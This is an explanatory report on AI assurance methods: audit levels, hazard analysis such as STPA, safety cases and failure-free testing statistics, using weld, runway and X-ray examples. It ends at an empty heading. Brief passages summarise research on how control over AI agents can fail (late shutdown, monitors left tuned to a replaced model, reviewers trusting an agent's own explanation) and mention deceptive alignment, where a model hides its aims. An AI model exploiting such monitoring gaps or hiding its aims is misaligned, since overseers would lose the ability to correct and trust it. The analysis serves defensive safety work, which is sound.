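# Assuring the safety and resilience of AI systems across sectors: methods, assurance services and publicly owned tools

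## What assurance is and who provides it

AI assurance is the work of gathering evidence about an AI system, judging whether it shows that the system meets stated claims, and reporting the result so that other people can rely on it. A hospital that buys software for reading X-rays can rarely inspect how the maker built it or rerun the maker's tests, and the patient can do neither. An assessor, the person or body that judges the evidence, does this for them. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), divides the task into an information problem (finding out whether the system deserves trust) and a communication problem (getting that finding to the people who need it, in a form they can use). If an assessor solves only the communication problem, people will trust the system without good reason.

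The same AI model, with the same test scores, could be good enough for one job and unfit for another. Suppose a company sells one image-reading model for three jobs: looking for cracks in ultrasonic scans of reactor welds at a nuclear plant, finding the runway in pictures from an aircraft's cockpit camera, and flagging collapsed lungs on chest X-rays in a hospital. All three jobs are real. EPRI (2025), the research institute of the electric power industry, reported two field trials of AI-assisted reading of ultrasonic scans from reactor vessels, and in one of them review time fell from four days to about four hours. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) treats runway detection as a possible aid for airliners that fly with one pilot instead of two.

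### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

Several related terms refer to parts of assurance or to checks on the people who do it. The definitions below follow *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

| Term | What happens | In the weld job |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Someone measures characteristics of a thing by a set procedure | A laboratory runs the model on scans of welds with known cracks and counts the misses |
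| Audit | Someone collects information and judges objectively how far a thing meets stated requirements | An auditor compares the maker's test records with the plant operator's specification |
| Certification | An independent body issues a statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements | A certifier declares that the model meets an inspection standard |
| Accreditation | An independent body issues a statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent | A national body confirms that the certifier is fit to certify such models |

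After a test, someone still has to judge whether it was the right one and whether the result is good enough for the job. In an assurance engagement under the accountants' international standard (the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is one edition), the practitioner decides which procedures to use and must reach a conclusion. If the practitioner only carries out procedures the client has agreed and reports the findings, the work is not assurance.

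"Audit" causes the most confusion. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) found people using it both for checks of a company against rules, as in a tax audit, and for experiments on a system's behaviour, such as submitting two equally qualified CVs, one under a white British name and one under a South Asian name. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) proposed a clearer distinction between compliance assurance and risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and needs an independent assessor. Risk assurance is an open-ended investigation of what harm the system could do, for which outsiders may bring expertise but independence is optional. Making independence optional seems too lax when people outside the company have to rely on the findings. Even if a maker's own list of risks is thorough, a hospital using the system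 cannot know what was left off it.

Compliance assurance needs agreed standards, and many AI standards are still in draft or little used. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI. Such a certificate covers how a company runs its AI work, so it would not establish that, for example, its crack-detection model works.

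ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about something that has already happened is true, while validation confirms only that a claim about future use is plausible. Most safety claims are about future use and so fall under validation.

### Safety and resilience

A system is safe in a stated setting when the risk that it will contribute to harm is acceptably low. It is resilient when it maintains an acceptable level of service under faults, attacks or changed conditions, and recovers afterwards. A system can have either property without the other.

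The runway camera shows how safety and resilience can differ. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes such a system for use in clear daylight without fog, when the aircraft is inside a defined approach path and the runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible. Suppose one version switches itself off at the first trace of haze, alerts the pilots and stays off until the next flight. It is safe, provided the pilots can land without it, but hardly resilient, since a smear on the lens is enough to shut it down. A second version that works through haze, changes to a spare camera when the first one fails and restarts within a second of a software crash is resilient, but it is dangerous if it places the runway some way to the left of its true position.

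Safety and resilience are less distinct when nobody can take over from the system. If the aircraft had no pilot and no other landing aid, the system switching off would be a hazard, so safety would require resilience. An assessor therefore has to know what happens after the system stops before judging whether stopping is safe.

### The model and the system around it

In the runway detection task, the neural network only draws a box around the runway in the image. Other software uses that box to work out the aircraft's position, and the pilots or the autopilot act on the result. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* notes that errors in the first step spread down the chain and could compromise the whole landing guidance system. An assessor who tests the model alone can measure how well its boxes fit the runway, but has to examine the whole chain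 to judge whether the aircraft will land safely.

In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial model on mock-up welds with known flaws. The model found 92.5% of the flaws (with 95% bounds of roughly 81% and 99%) and missed three. Only 44% of its flaw calls were correct. A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls.

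Whether that is good enough depends on what the inspector does. If the inspector still reads every scan, the model is a second check, and its misses do little harm as long as the inspector stays careful. If the inspector opens only the areas the model flags, which is what saves a lot of time, a crack the model misses may go undetected. Repeated false calls could also lead inspectors to dismiss the flags. The industry already treats these uses differently. EPRI says a plant can use its tool as a backup after some training and without formal qualification, but a utility that wants official credit for the technique is working through qualification with its regulator.

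A system's performance also depends on the setting in which it is used. In a separate trial, Elen and colleagues trained a neural network on scans of a steel plate with saw cuts, then applied it to a pipe section with fatigue cracks. The network labelled all 480 samples sound, missing all 128 that had flaws. Its accuracy was still 73%, because the other 352 samples had no flaw.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common performance score) that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers specified, because harm also arises from how components, people and organisations interact. They consider good benchmark scores necessary but not sufficient to establish safety. One of their examples is a model that American health providers used to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted costs as a proxy for medical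 need. Because Black patients spent less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but still did not see the problem with their choice of measure.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an abstraction error to treat one part of a system as if it stood for the whole. They observe that strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities at low risk, while a model that behaves well in isolation can do damage once someone connects it to other tools. It is a similar mistake to assume that an assessment still holds after the system changes. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes, many applications rely on a model that an outside supplier can update without the application owner's control, so the system that an assessor examined in March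 may not be the one running in June.

A drawback of the wider view is that it sets no clear limit on what to assess. Kroll and colleagues count incentives, culture and political and economic forces as parts of an AI system, and no assessor can examine all of those to the same depth. Model tests are cheaper and easier to repeat. A sensible minimum is for the assessor to state where the examined system ends and what the conclusion assumes about everything outside it.

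### Who assesses, and how thoroughly

A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the product, such as a manufacturer testing its own weld model. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a plant operator trying the model before buying it. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is neither, such as an unconnected laboratory examining the model.

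Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. The vocabulary classes regulators who protect consumers as second-party because they represent users' interests, although people debating AI tend to call anyone outside the company a third party. It also defines independence as freedom from another body's control or authority, and treats freedom from conflicts of interest separately, under impartiality. A laboratory can therefore be independent in this sense even if it strongly wants another contract from the maker.

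CDEI argued that first- and second-party assessments will often fall short because the companies involved have a business interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues add that company staff know the system well but lack credibility, while outsiders often lack the access they need to assess the risk. Third-party assessors therefore need access to the evidence as well as independence.

The amount of work an assessor does can vary, whoever the assessor is. Accountants recognise two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. The practitioner might examine fewer items, or rely more on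 questions to staff and less on tests of the company's controls.

For the weld model, a limited engagement might consist of interviewing the maker, reading its test report and making a few spot checks. The assessor would then conclude that nothing suggested the reported detection rate was wrong. For reasonable assurance, the assessor might obtain the raw scans, grade them again, inspect the mock-ups and then state that the reported rate is right. A hurried reader could easily mistake the first conclusion for the second. Neither conclusion shows whether 92.5% is enough, because that depends on the criteria.

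Even reasonable assurance does not provide certainty because, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, assessors test selectively, internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The text adds that the level of assurance does not ordinarily lend itself to being quantified.

Brundage and colleagues carry this idea over to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, with four levels in place of two:

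- **Limited.** In a few weeks, with access mainly through the ordinary programming interface, assessors might report that they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They take much of the company's word on trust.
- **Moderate.** Over some months they might reproduce the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release rules. Sophisticated fraud could still escape them.
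- **High.** Assessors stay for years, see all major training runs and can examine any area of concern.
- **Very high.** The checks should hold up even against a company that is actively trying to deceive them.

The team estimated, with what they called very high uncertainty, that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the team regarded the first level as the peak of current practice and the upper two as not yet feasible.

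### Assurance as a service

In assurance as a service, an outside assessor supplies assurance repeatedly, for a fee or under a public mandate. The 2021 roadmap from the UK's CDEI traces the idea to accounting and describes its spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. In accounting, investors cannot inspect a company's books, so an independent firm inspects them and publishes an opinion.

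The roadmap takes five elements of an assurance engagement from the accountants. The first is three parties: one responsible for the subject, a practitioner who examines it, and a user who relies on the result. The other four are a subject that the practitioner can examine consistently, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. In the X-ray job, the parties would be the maker, the assessor and the hospital, and the subject might be the maker's claim about how many collapsed lungs the model detects.

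The analogy with financial auditing is useful but imperfect. Financial auditors mostly examine past events, using criteria their profession settled long ago. An assessor of the X-ray model has to judge how it will perform on next year's patients, often without an agreed threshold. The UK government guidance also applies the term "as a service" to professional firms that help clients build good governance, but the accounting standard excludes consulting of this kind from assurance because it is done only for the client's benefit. Market-size figures, such as the roughly £1 billion that the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives for the UK in 2024, may therefore include work that an accountant would not call assurance.

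The five elements also leave out money and power. CDEI itself warned that companies could commission assurance selectively, to polish a reputation. Five further questions bring this into view, and they can describe any arrangement, private or public:

1. **Who chooses the assessor?** A maker with a free choice can shop around for a lenient one.
2. **Who pays?** The accounting standard allows for an engaging party other than the company under examination, such as a legislature or the users themselves. An assessor who lives on fees from makers has a reason to keep them content.
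3. **Who sets the criteria?** A maker might prefer to count how many collapsed lungs the model flags. A hospital might care more about how soon a doctor looks at them.
4. **Who sees the report?** It may go to the maker alone, to a regulator in full, or to the public in summary.
5. **Who decides what follows?** Somebody may have the power to keep the product off the market. Sometimes nobody does, and a bad report changes nothing.

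The answers can differ greatly even between careful arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored the mock-up study of the weld model. Researchers at a national laboratory wrote the grading criteria and presented the misses and false calls at an industry conference. The study was research, and no approval depended on it. For many medical devices in the European Union, by contrast, the maker chooses and pays a private certifier, called a notified body, and cannot sell the device without its certificate.

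Assurance needs evidence about both the AI system and the arrangement for assessing it. For the system, engineers can analyse how it might contribute to harm, prove mathematical properties of it, test it under controlled conditions and collect field records once it is in use. Evidence about the arrangement comes from case histories in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, from experiments in which researchers vary who picks or pays the assessor, and from surveys of the people who buy and sell assurance. These kinds of evidence differ in strength and rarely address the same question. For example, a proof about the weld model does not show whether an inspector will heed the model's flags, and a survey finding that buyers are satisfied does not establish that anyone is safer.

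## Hazard analysis and assurance cases as evidence

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could contribute to harm. Engineers can start it early in the design, so it is often the first evidence an assessor sees. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system holds in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety.

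In aviation, hazard analysis seems to matter more than catching mistakes in code. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace failures to requirements that did not cover all the hazards. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

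### Looking for broken parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. The analyst fills in a table with the ways each component could fail, the causes, and the effects on the whole system. For the runway camera, one row might record that the lens heater fails, ice forms, the network receives a blurred image and guidance drops out during the approach. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, points out that each row covers a single failure, so analysts miss harm that occurs only when several failures combine. They also spend as much effort on harmless failures as on dangerous ones.

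A fault tree works downward from one unwanted event. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 to study how a Minuteman missile could launch by accident. One of its early examples was a hot water tank that bursts. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to lift (A) and the heating also fails to shut off, because of a fault in the temperature device (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D). In logical form:

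burst = A and (B or C or D)

The smallest combinations that cause the event, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are A with B, A with C, and A with D. The relief valve appears in all of them, so it deserves the most attention. If the failures are independent, the probability of a burst is

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(D))]

If each part fails once in 1,000 demands, this comes to about three in a million.

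Multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts can mislead when one cause affects several parts. Engineers originally thought the two O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger would fail independently, but low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a poor chance of mission success that it discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident, and it relied instead on FMEA and other qualitative methods.

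Both methods look for failures, so they can miss the kind of accident that Kroll and colleagues describe, in which every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers expected the lander's leg sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

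### STPA on the runway job

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. A much shortened analysis of the runway camera can illustrate the method.

The first step is to list the losses that the people involved will not accept. Death or injury and damage to the aircraft are obvious ones. An airline might add a missed landing, because a camera system that fails in light haze wastes time and fuel. If the airline leaves that out, the analysis will cover safety but little of resilience.

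Analysts next identify the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Examples are "the aircraft leaves the safe approach path" and "the aircraft runs off the runway". "The network misplaces the runway" is a possible cause rather than a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, since analysts who do so tend to overlook other causes.

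The analyst then draws the control loop. In the landing system that *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes, the network locates the runway's four corners, and conventional software tracks them to estimate the aircraft's position. In a simple version of the loop, the autopilot is the controller, its steering commands are the control actions, and the position estimate is the feedback. The pilots are a level above and can disconnect the autopilot or abort the landing. Each controller acts on an internal picture of the situation, called a process model. The autopilot's model includes the aircraft's position relative to the runway's centreline.

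A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the autopilot's steering command |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | It makes no correction while the aircraft drifts off the centreline |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It turns the aircraft left when the aircraft is already lined up |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | It corrects the drift only when the aircraft is too low to manoeuvre |
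| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps turning after the aircraft has regained the centreline |

Leveson and Thomas say these categories are provably complete. Even so, an analyst can overlook an entry within a category.

The analyst works backwards from each entry to find its causes. If the autopilot turns left when the aircraft is already lined up, its process model must place the aircraft too far to the right. A damaged camera could explain this, and FMEA would probably catch it. But at an airport with parallel runways, the network could also pick out the left-hand runway when the pilots intend to land on the right-hand one. It would still locate all four corners of that runway correctly and meet the maker's specification, which was to find runways.

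Each cause then leads to a requirement. The software must check that the detected runway is the expected one and that its corners are geometrically consistent. Both checks also appear in *Formal and Practical Elements*. If the camera and satellite positions differ by more than a set distance, the system must warn the pilots in time to abort the landing. The test images must include parallel runways.

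The analysis does not give a value for the "set distance". Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) in similar places in their own examples. Engineers have to get this value from flight tests, simulations and measurements of how quickly pilots react.

Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons they describe, STPA found every cause the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because Leveson developed the method and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details. Other researchers have had encouraging results. Jatho and colleagues, cited in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), used STPA on a prescription-drug monitoring system and on face recognition in criminal justice. They found previously unrecognised hazards in both, though this does not show how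 many they missed.

### A small assurance case for the X-ray job

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Authors often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Here is a small one for the hospital that uses a model to flag collapsed lungs. All the details and figures are invented.

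| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Moving flagged X-rays to the front of the queue does not make dangerous delays in treating collapsed lungs more common |
| Context | Adults in one emergency department, two named X-ray machines, and a radiologist who still reads every image |
| Argument | The change could add dangerous delays in only three ways, and each is sufficiently rare: the model misses a collapsed lung and the image waits behind others, the software stalls the queue, or radiologists read unflagged images less carefully |
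| Evidence | The model flagged 94 of 100 collapsed lungs in past X-rays; the old queue took over within a minute in forced crashes; a four-week trial found no drop in radiologists' accuracy on unflagged images |

The argument depends on the hazard analysis, because the word "only" assumes that the analyst found every important source of delay.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Suppose a reviewer notices that 80 of the 100 test images show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model may have learned to recognise the tube. When the maker separates the results, it finds that the model flagged 79 of the 80 patients with drains but only 15 of the 20 without. Patients with drains are already being treated, so the faster queue should help the untreated patients most, and the model missed a quarter of them. With only 20 such images, the true share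 missed could be close to half.

The original test result is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim that dangerous misses are rare. The top claim depends on ruling out all three sources of delay, so it loses its support too, however good the other evidence is. The top claim may still be true, since the missed patients might wait only a few minutes longer, but the hospital does not yet have adequate reason to rely on it.

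The maker could test the model on several hundred untreated patients. If the detection rate stays low, the hospital could change the system, for example by guaranteeing that no unflagged X-ray waits longer than it would have under the old queue. The first part of the argument would then depend mainly on the queue rule, which is easier to check than the model. Stating the claim specifically for untreated patients might have exposed the problem before anyone ran the test.

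### AMLAS, SACE and Assurance 2.0

Developers do not have to design such arguments from scratch. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance*, from the University of York, includes a free method for machine-learning components called AMLAS. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. For the X-ray model, they might look like this:

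1. **Scoping.** The team describes the model's task and setting, and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns these into measurable targets for the model, such as a minimum detection rate for untreated patients.
3. **Data.** The team specifies and collects the images, then explains why they suit the task. A careful team would notice the chest drains here.
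4. **Learning.** Developers train the model, record their design choices and run internal tests.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the model against its requirements, using data that the developers did not use.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers connect the model to the hospital's systems and check that it still meets its requirements there.

AMLAS covers only the component. Its companion, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system, including its surroundings, the hazardous situations it could meet and what happens when conditions fall outside the intended range. For the runway system, the network's detection rate would belong in the AMLAS case, while the handover to the pilots in fog would belong in the SACE case. York's BIG Argument combines the two methods and extends them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The centre reports that organisations in several sectors use AMLAS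 and SACE, which suggests the methods are practical but doesn't show that they prevent accidents.

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, sets a stricter standard for the argument. They want it to be "indefeasible", meaning roughly that no credible new doubt would overturn the conclusion. Authors must justify each step separately and record the defeaters they considered, along with their answers. They also judge evidence by how well it distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One way to express this, for a claim C and evidence E, is the ratio

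P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)

Evidence strongly supports a claim only when the ratio is well above 1. In the X-ray example, a model that mostly recognised drains could also have scored about 94 out of 100 on the original test. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the score is weak evidence that the model can find untreated collapsed lungs.

### General-purpose AI

These methods are harder to apply when nobody knows what people will use a model for. Bloomfield and Rushby note that foundation models (large models that developers build into many products) have no single setting in which to look for hazards. They conclude that the developers of each application have to do most of the hazard analysis.

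*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted form of STPA to a deliberately narrow task, in which an AI agent can list calendar events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, then mentions the appointment in an email to colleagues. The paper identifies two losses to prevent, leaks of private information and late notice to people attending an event. It turns these into two rules, that private data must not reach anyone without permission and that the agent must email each attendee after every change.

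They then checked the rules in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed the agent to reschedule meetings. This is a stronger result than a test of a few hundred emails, but it applies to the formal model and assumes that someone has correctly labelled which data are private. The team had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

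In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger system, a generic AI company that uses an AI agent to write code for its own systems. They modelled the company from public documents and applied STPA with two related methods. One of these methods is used to find gaps in an early description of who controls what. With it, they found that the published frameworks name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody with the authority to reduce it, or to pause or restrict the model.

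With STPA, the team found that staff could make the right decision to shut down an agent but still act too late, because a warning was waiting in a queue or approval took too long. Their remaining method examines how normal variation in everyday work can add up to harm. Using it, they identified two possible problems. A company might replace a model overnight while its monitors remained tuned to the old one, and reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code might confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

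None of these findings came from testing the model, which is a good argument for analysing the wider system. However, Carlucci and colleagues did not show that the problems occur at any real company, and they declined to rank them without operating data. They also accept that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also argues for looking beyond the model.

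Analysts now use language models to help with hazard analysis. Carlucci's team used one to suggest causes of unsafe actions and warned that this could skew which causes people considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, instructions that change between runs, and reports issued with unresolved errors. An assessor who receives an AI-assisted hazard analysis should probably ask for records of how the developer produced it.

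Safety cases for frontier models have so far focused mostly on the decision to release a model. Feakins and colleagues reviewed these cases and found that developers tend to argue that a model is safe because tests of the finished model revealed no dangerous ability. They compare this with aviation, where the safety case for an engine rests on decisions throughout its design as well as on tests. They also criticise one template for presenting evidence that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without explaining how the evidence supports that claim.

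Their own example covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers'. It includes controls from training through to use after release. Its evidence comes from published research, so it shows how to arrange an argument but does not establish that a particular model is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* instead offers reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. Templates could save work and make cases easier to compare, but they could also encourage authors to fill in boxes without thinking about the specific system.

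### Criticisms and replies

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. The main reply is to make authors search for defeaters (objections that could undermine their argument), as Assurance 2.0 does. This should help, but an author who wants approval can still choose weak objections that are easy to answer. A reviewer with access to the evidence and no stake in the result seems a better safeguard.

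Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) is the best-known warning about paperwork replacing analysis. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that they had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and that writing the case had become a box-ticking exercise.

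Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Feakins and colleagues call the problem "paper safety" and argue that a proper case develops with the system and continues until the system leaves service. This is reasonable, but it also raises doubts about current AI practice. A developer who writes the case after training a model is, like those who wrote the Nimrod's, justifying an existing design under pressure to reach a favourable conclusion.

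A well-organised argument can also hide evidence that is too weak for its claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives aviation's target for large aircraft as no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Developers often support a neural network mainly with its results on images kept out of training, which is insufficient for an assurance case according to the paper. No realistic image test could support a figure that low by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby propose claiming less for the network and surrounding it with simpler components, such as a runtime monitor, that engineers can assure by conventional means. This works only when the simpler component can recognise danger without relying on the same kind of network.

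Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The disagreement is partly about what companies will do in practice. If they write the conclusion first, Greenblatt's concern seems justified.

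There is little evidence that assurance cases improve decisions. In a 2017 study for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined their effectiveness, mainly through a literature survey and interviews with practitioners. These methods can show why people value assurance cases, but not whether they make better decisions with them. A more convincing study would give two groups of assessors the same evidence, with planted flaws, and give only one group the assurance case's structured argument. Researchers could then compare how many flaws each group found and how often it approved an unsafe system.

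### What analysis can show before a system runs

Analysis can reveal faults in a design before anyone is at risk. An engineer with a diagram and a few timings can show that a warning would reach the pilots after their last chance to abort a landing, or that nobody has the authority to shut down an agent. A formal check like the one on the calendar agent can rule out certain sequences of actions, but only if the real system matches the model. Analysis also helps testers choose which cases to test, such as parallel runways or patients without chest drains.

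Hazard analysis alone cannot establish how often a neural network will make a mistake, or whether radiologists will become less careful after months of good results. It also cannot prove that the list of hazards is complete. An assessor can reasonably reject a system because its analysis is poor, but should require more than a good analysis before approving one.

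## Proof and probability as evidence

An assessor has to run a weld-inspection model many times to estimate from the results how often it will miss a crack. For some narrower properties, a mathematical proof can replace testing. Both kinds of evidence depend on assumptions that someone has to justify separately.

### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose the maker of the weld model claims that it misses fewer than 1 crack in 1,000. Let p be the probability of a miss. If the cracks are independent trials, the model finds n cracks in a row with probability

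(1 − p)^n

The assessor wants a run so long that a model with p = 1/1,000 would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The exact figure for the weld claim is 2,995 cracks tested without a miss. The same rule applies to operating hours. Supporting aviation's target of one failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000.

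"95% confidence" means that a model whose miss rate is at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a model which passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. A model that misses only 1 crack in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect score on a small test of 40 flaws, roughly the number in the mock-up study by Elen and colleagues, would rule out only miss rates above about 7%.

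A test that allows one miss needs about 4,740 cracks, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. The assessor must set the number of allowed misses before testing starts, because a maker who keeps extending the test until the figures look right has more than a 5% chance of getting a bad model through. A run of 2,995 cracks with one miss supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1.6 in 1,000.

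### When the count misleads

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the test cases match the operational profile (the mix of inputs and conditions in real use), and that the system stays the same.

Independence fails when one cause produces many failures. If the 2,995 scans show only 100 different cracks from various angles, they may be worth little more than 100 trials, which would support a miss rate below about 3%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such clustering with one extra number, the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. The chance of n straight successes becomes

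(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p ÷ (1 − p)]^(n − 1)

With p = 1/1,000 and λ = 0.9, misses come in bursts of ten on average, and the system passes all 2,995 trials 74% of the time instead of 5%. If λ = 1, the system passes every trial or fails every trial. A system with a miss rate slightly above 1 in 10,000 would then pass with a probability of almost 0.9999, however many trials were run.

A mismatch between the test data and the operational profile can undermine a reliability claim just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model misses 1 crack in 10,000 in smooth welds but 1 in 50 in rough ones. If rough welds supply 1% of the test cracks, the overall miss rate is about 1 in 3,300, and the claim holds. At a plant where rough welds supply a fifth of the cracks, this distribution shift raises the miss rate to about 1 in 245. An assessor who knows the new mix can reweight the results, but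 only about 30 of the 2,995 test cracks are in rough welds. Even if the model finds all 30, its miss rate on rough welds could still be nearly 10%.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. A maker who fixes the cause of a miss therefore has to start counting again from zero. Even a small change can justify this, because a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a way to carry some evidence over to a new version or environment. It requires prior knowledge of how the old and new failure rates compare, which a maker may find hard to supply after retraining a neural network.

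### The limits set out in 1993

Two papers turned this arithmetic into a general warning about software in critical roles. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior beliefs about a program who then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

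After the system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs a median time to failure of a million hours must more or less believe the system meets that target before testing starts.

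Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first and the rest get harder and harder to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait over a million years on average to see it fail once, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. They also extrapolated from six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. For programmers to reach the same target, finding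 just the last bug they needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Their argument has an exception that matters for some AI systems. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. A weld model is closer to this case than to a flight controller, since a computer can run thousands of stored scans overnight, but the supply of welds known for certain to be cracked limits the test.

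Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, they added, but the doubt had shifted to the simulator and to the oracle, the means of deciding whether each answer is right. If the person who labels the weld scans overlooks the same faint cracks as the model, the model's misses will be scored as correct.

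### Adding what the assessor already knows

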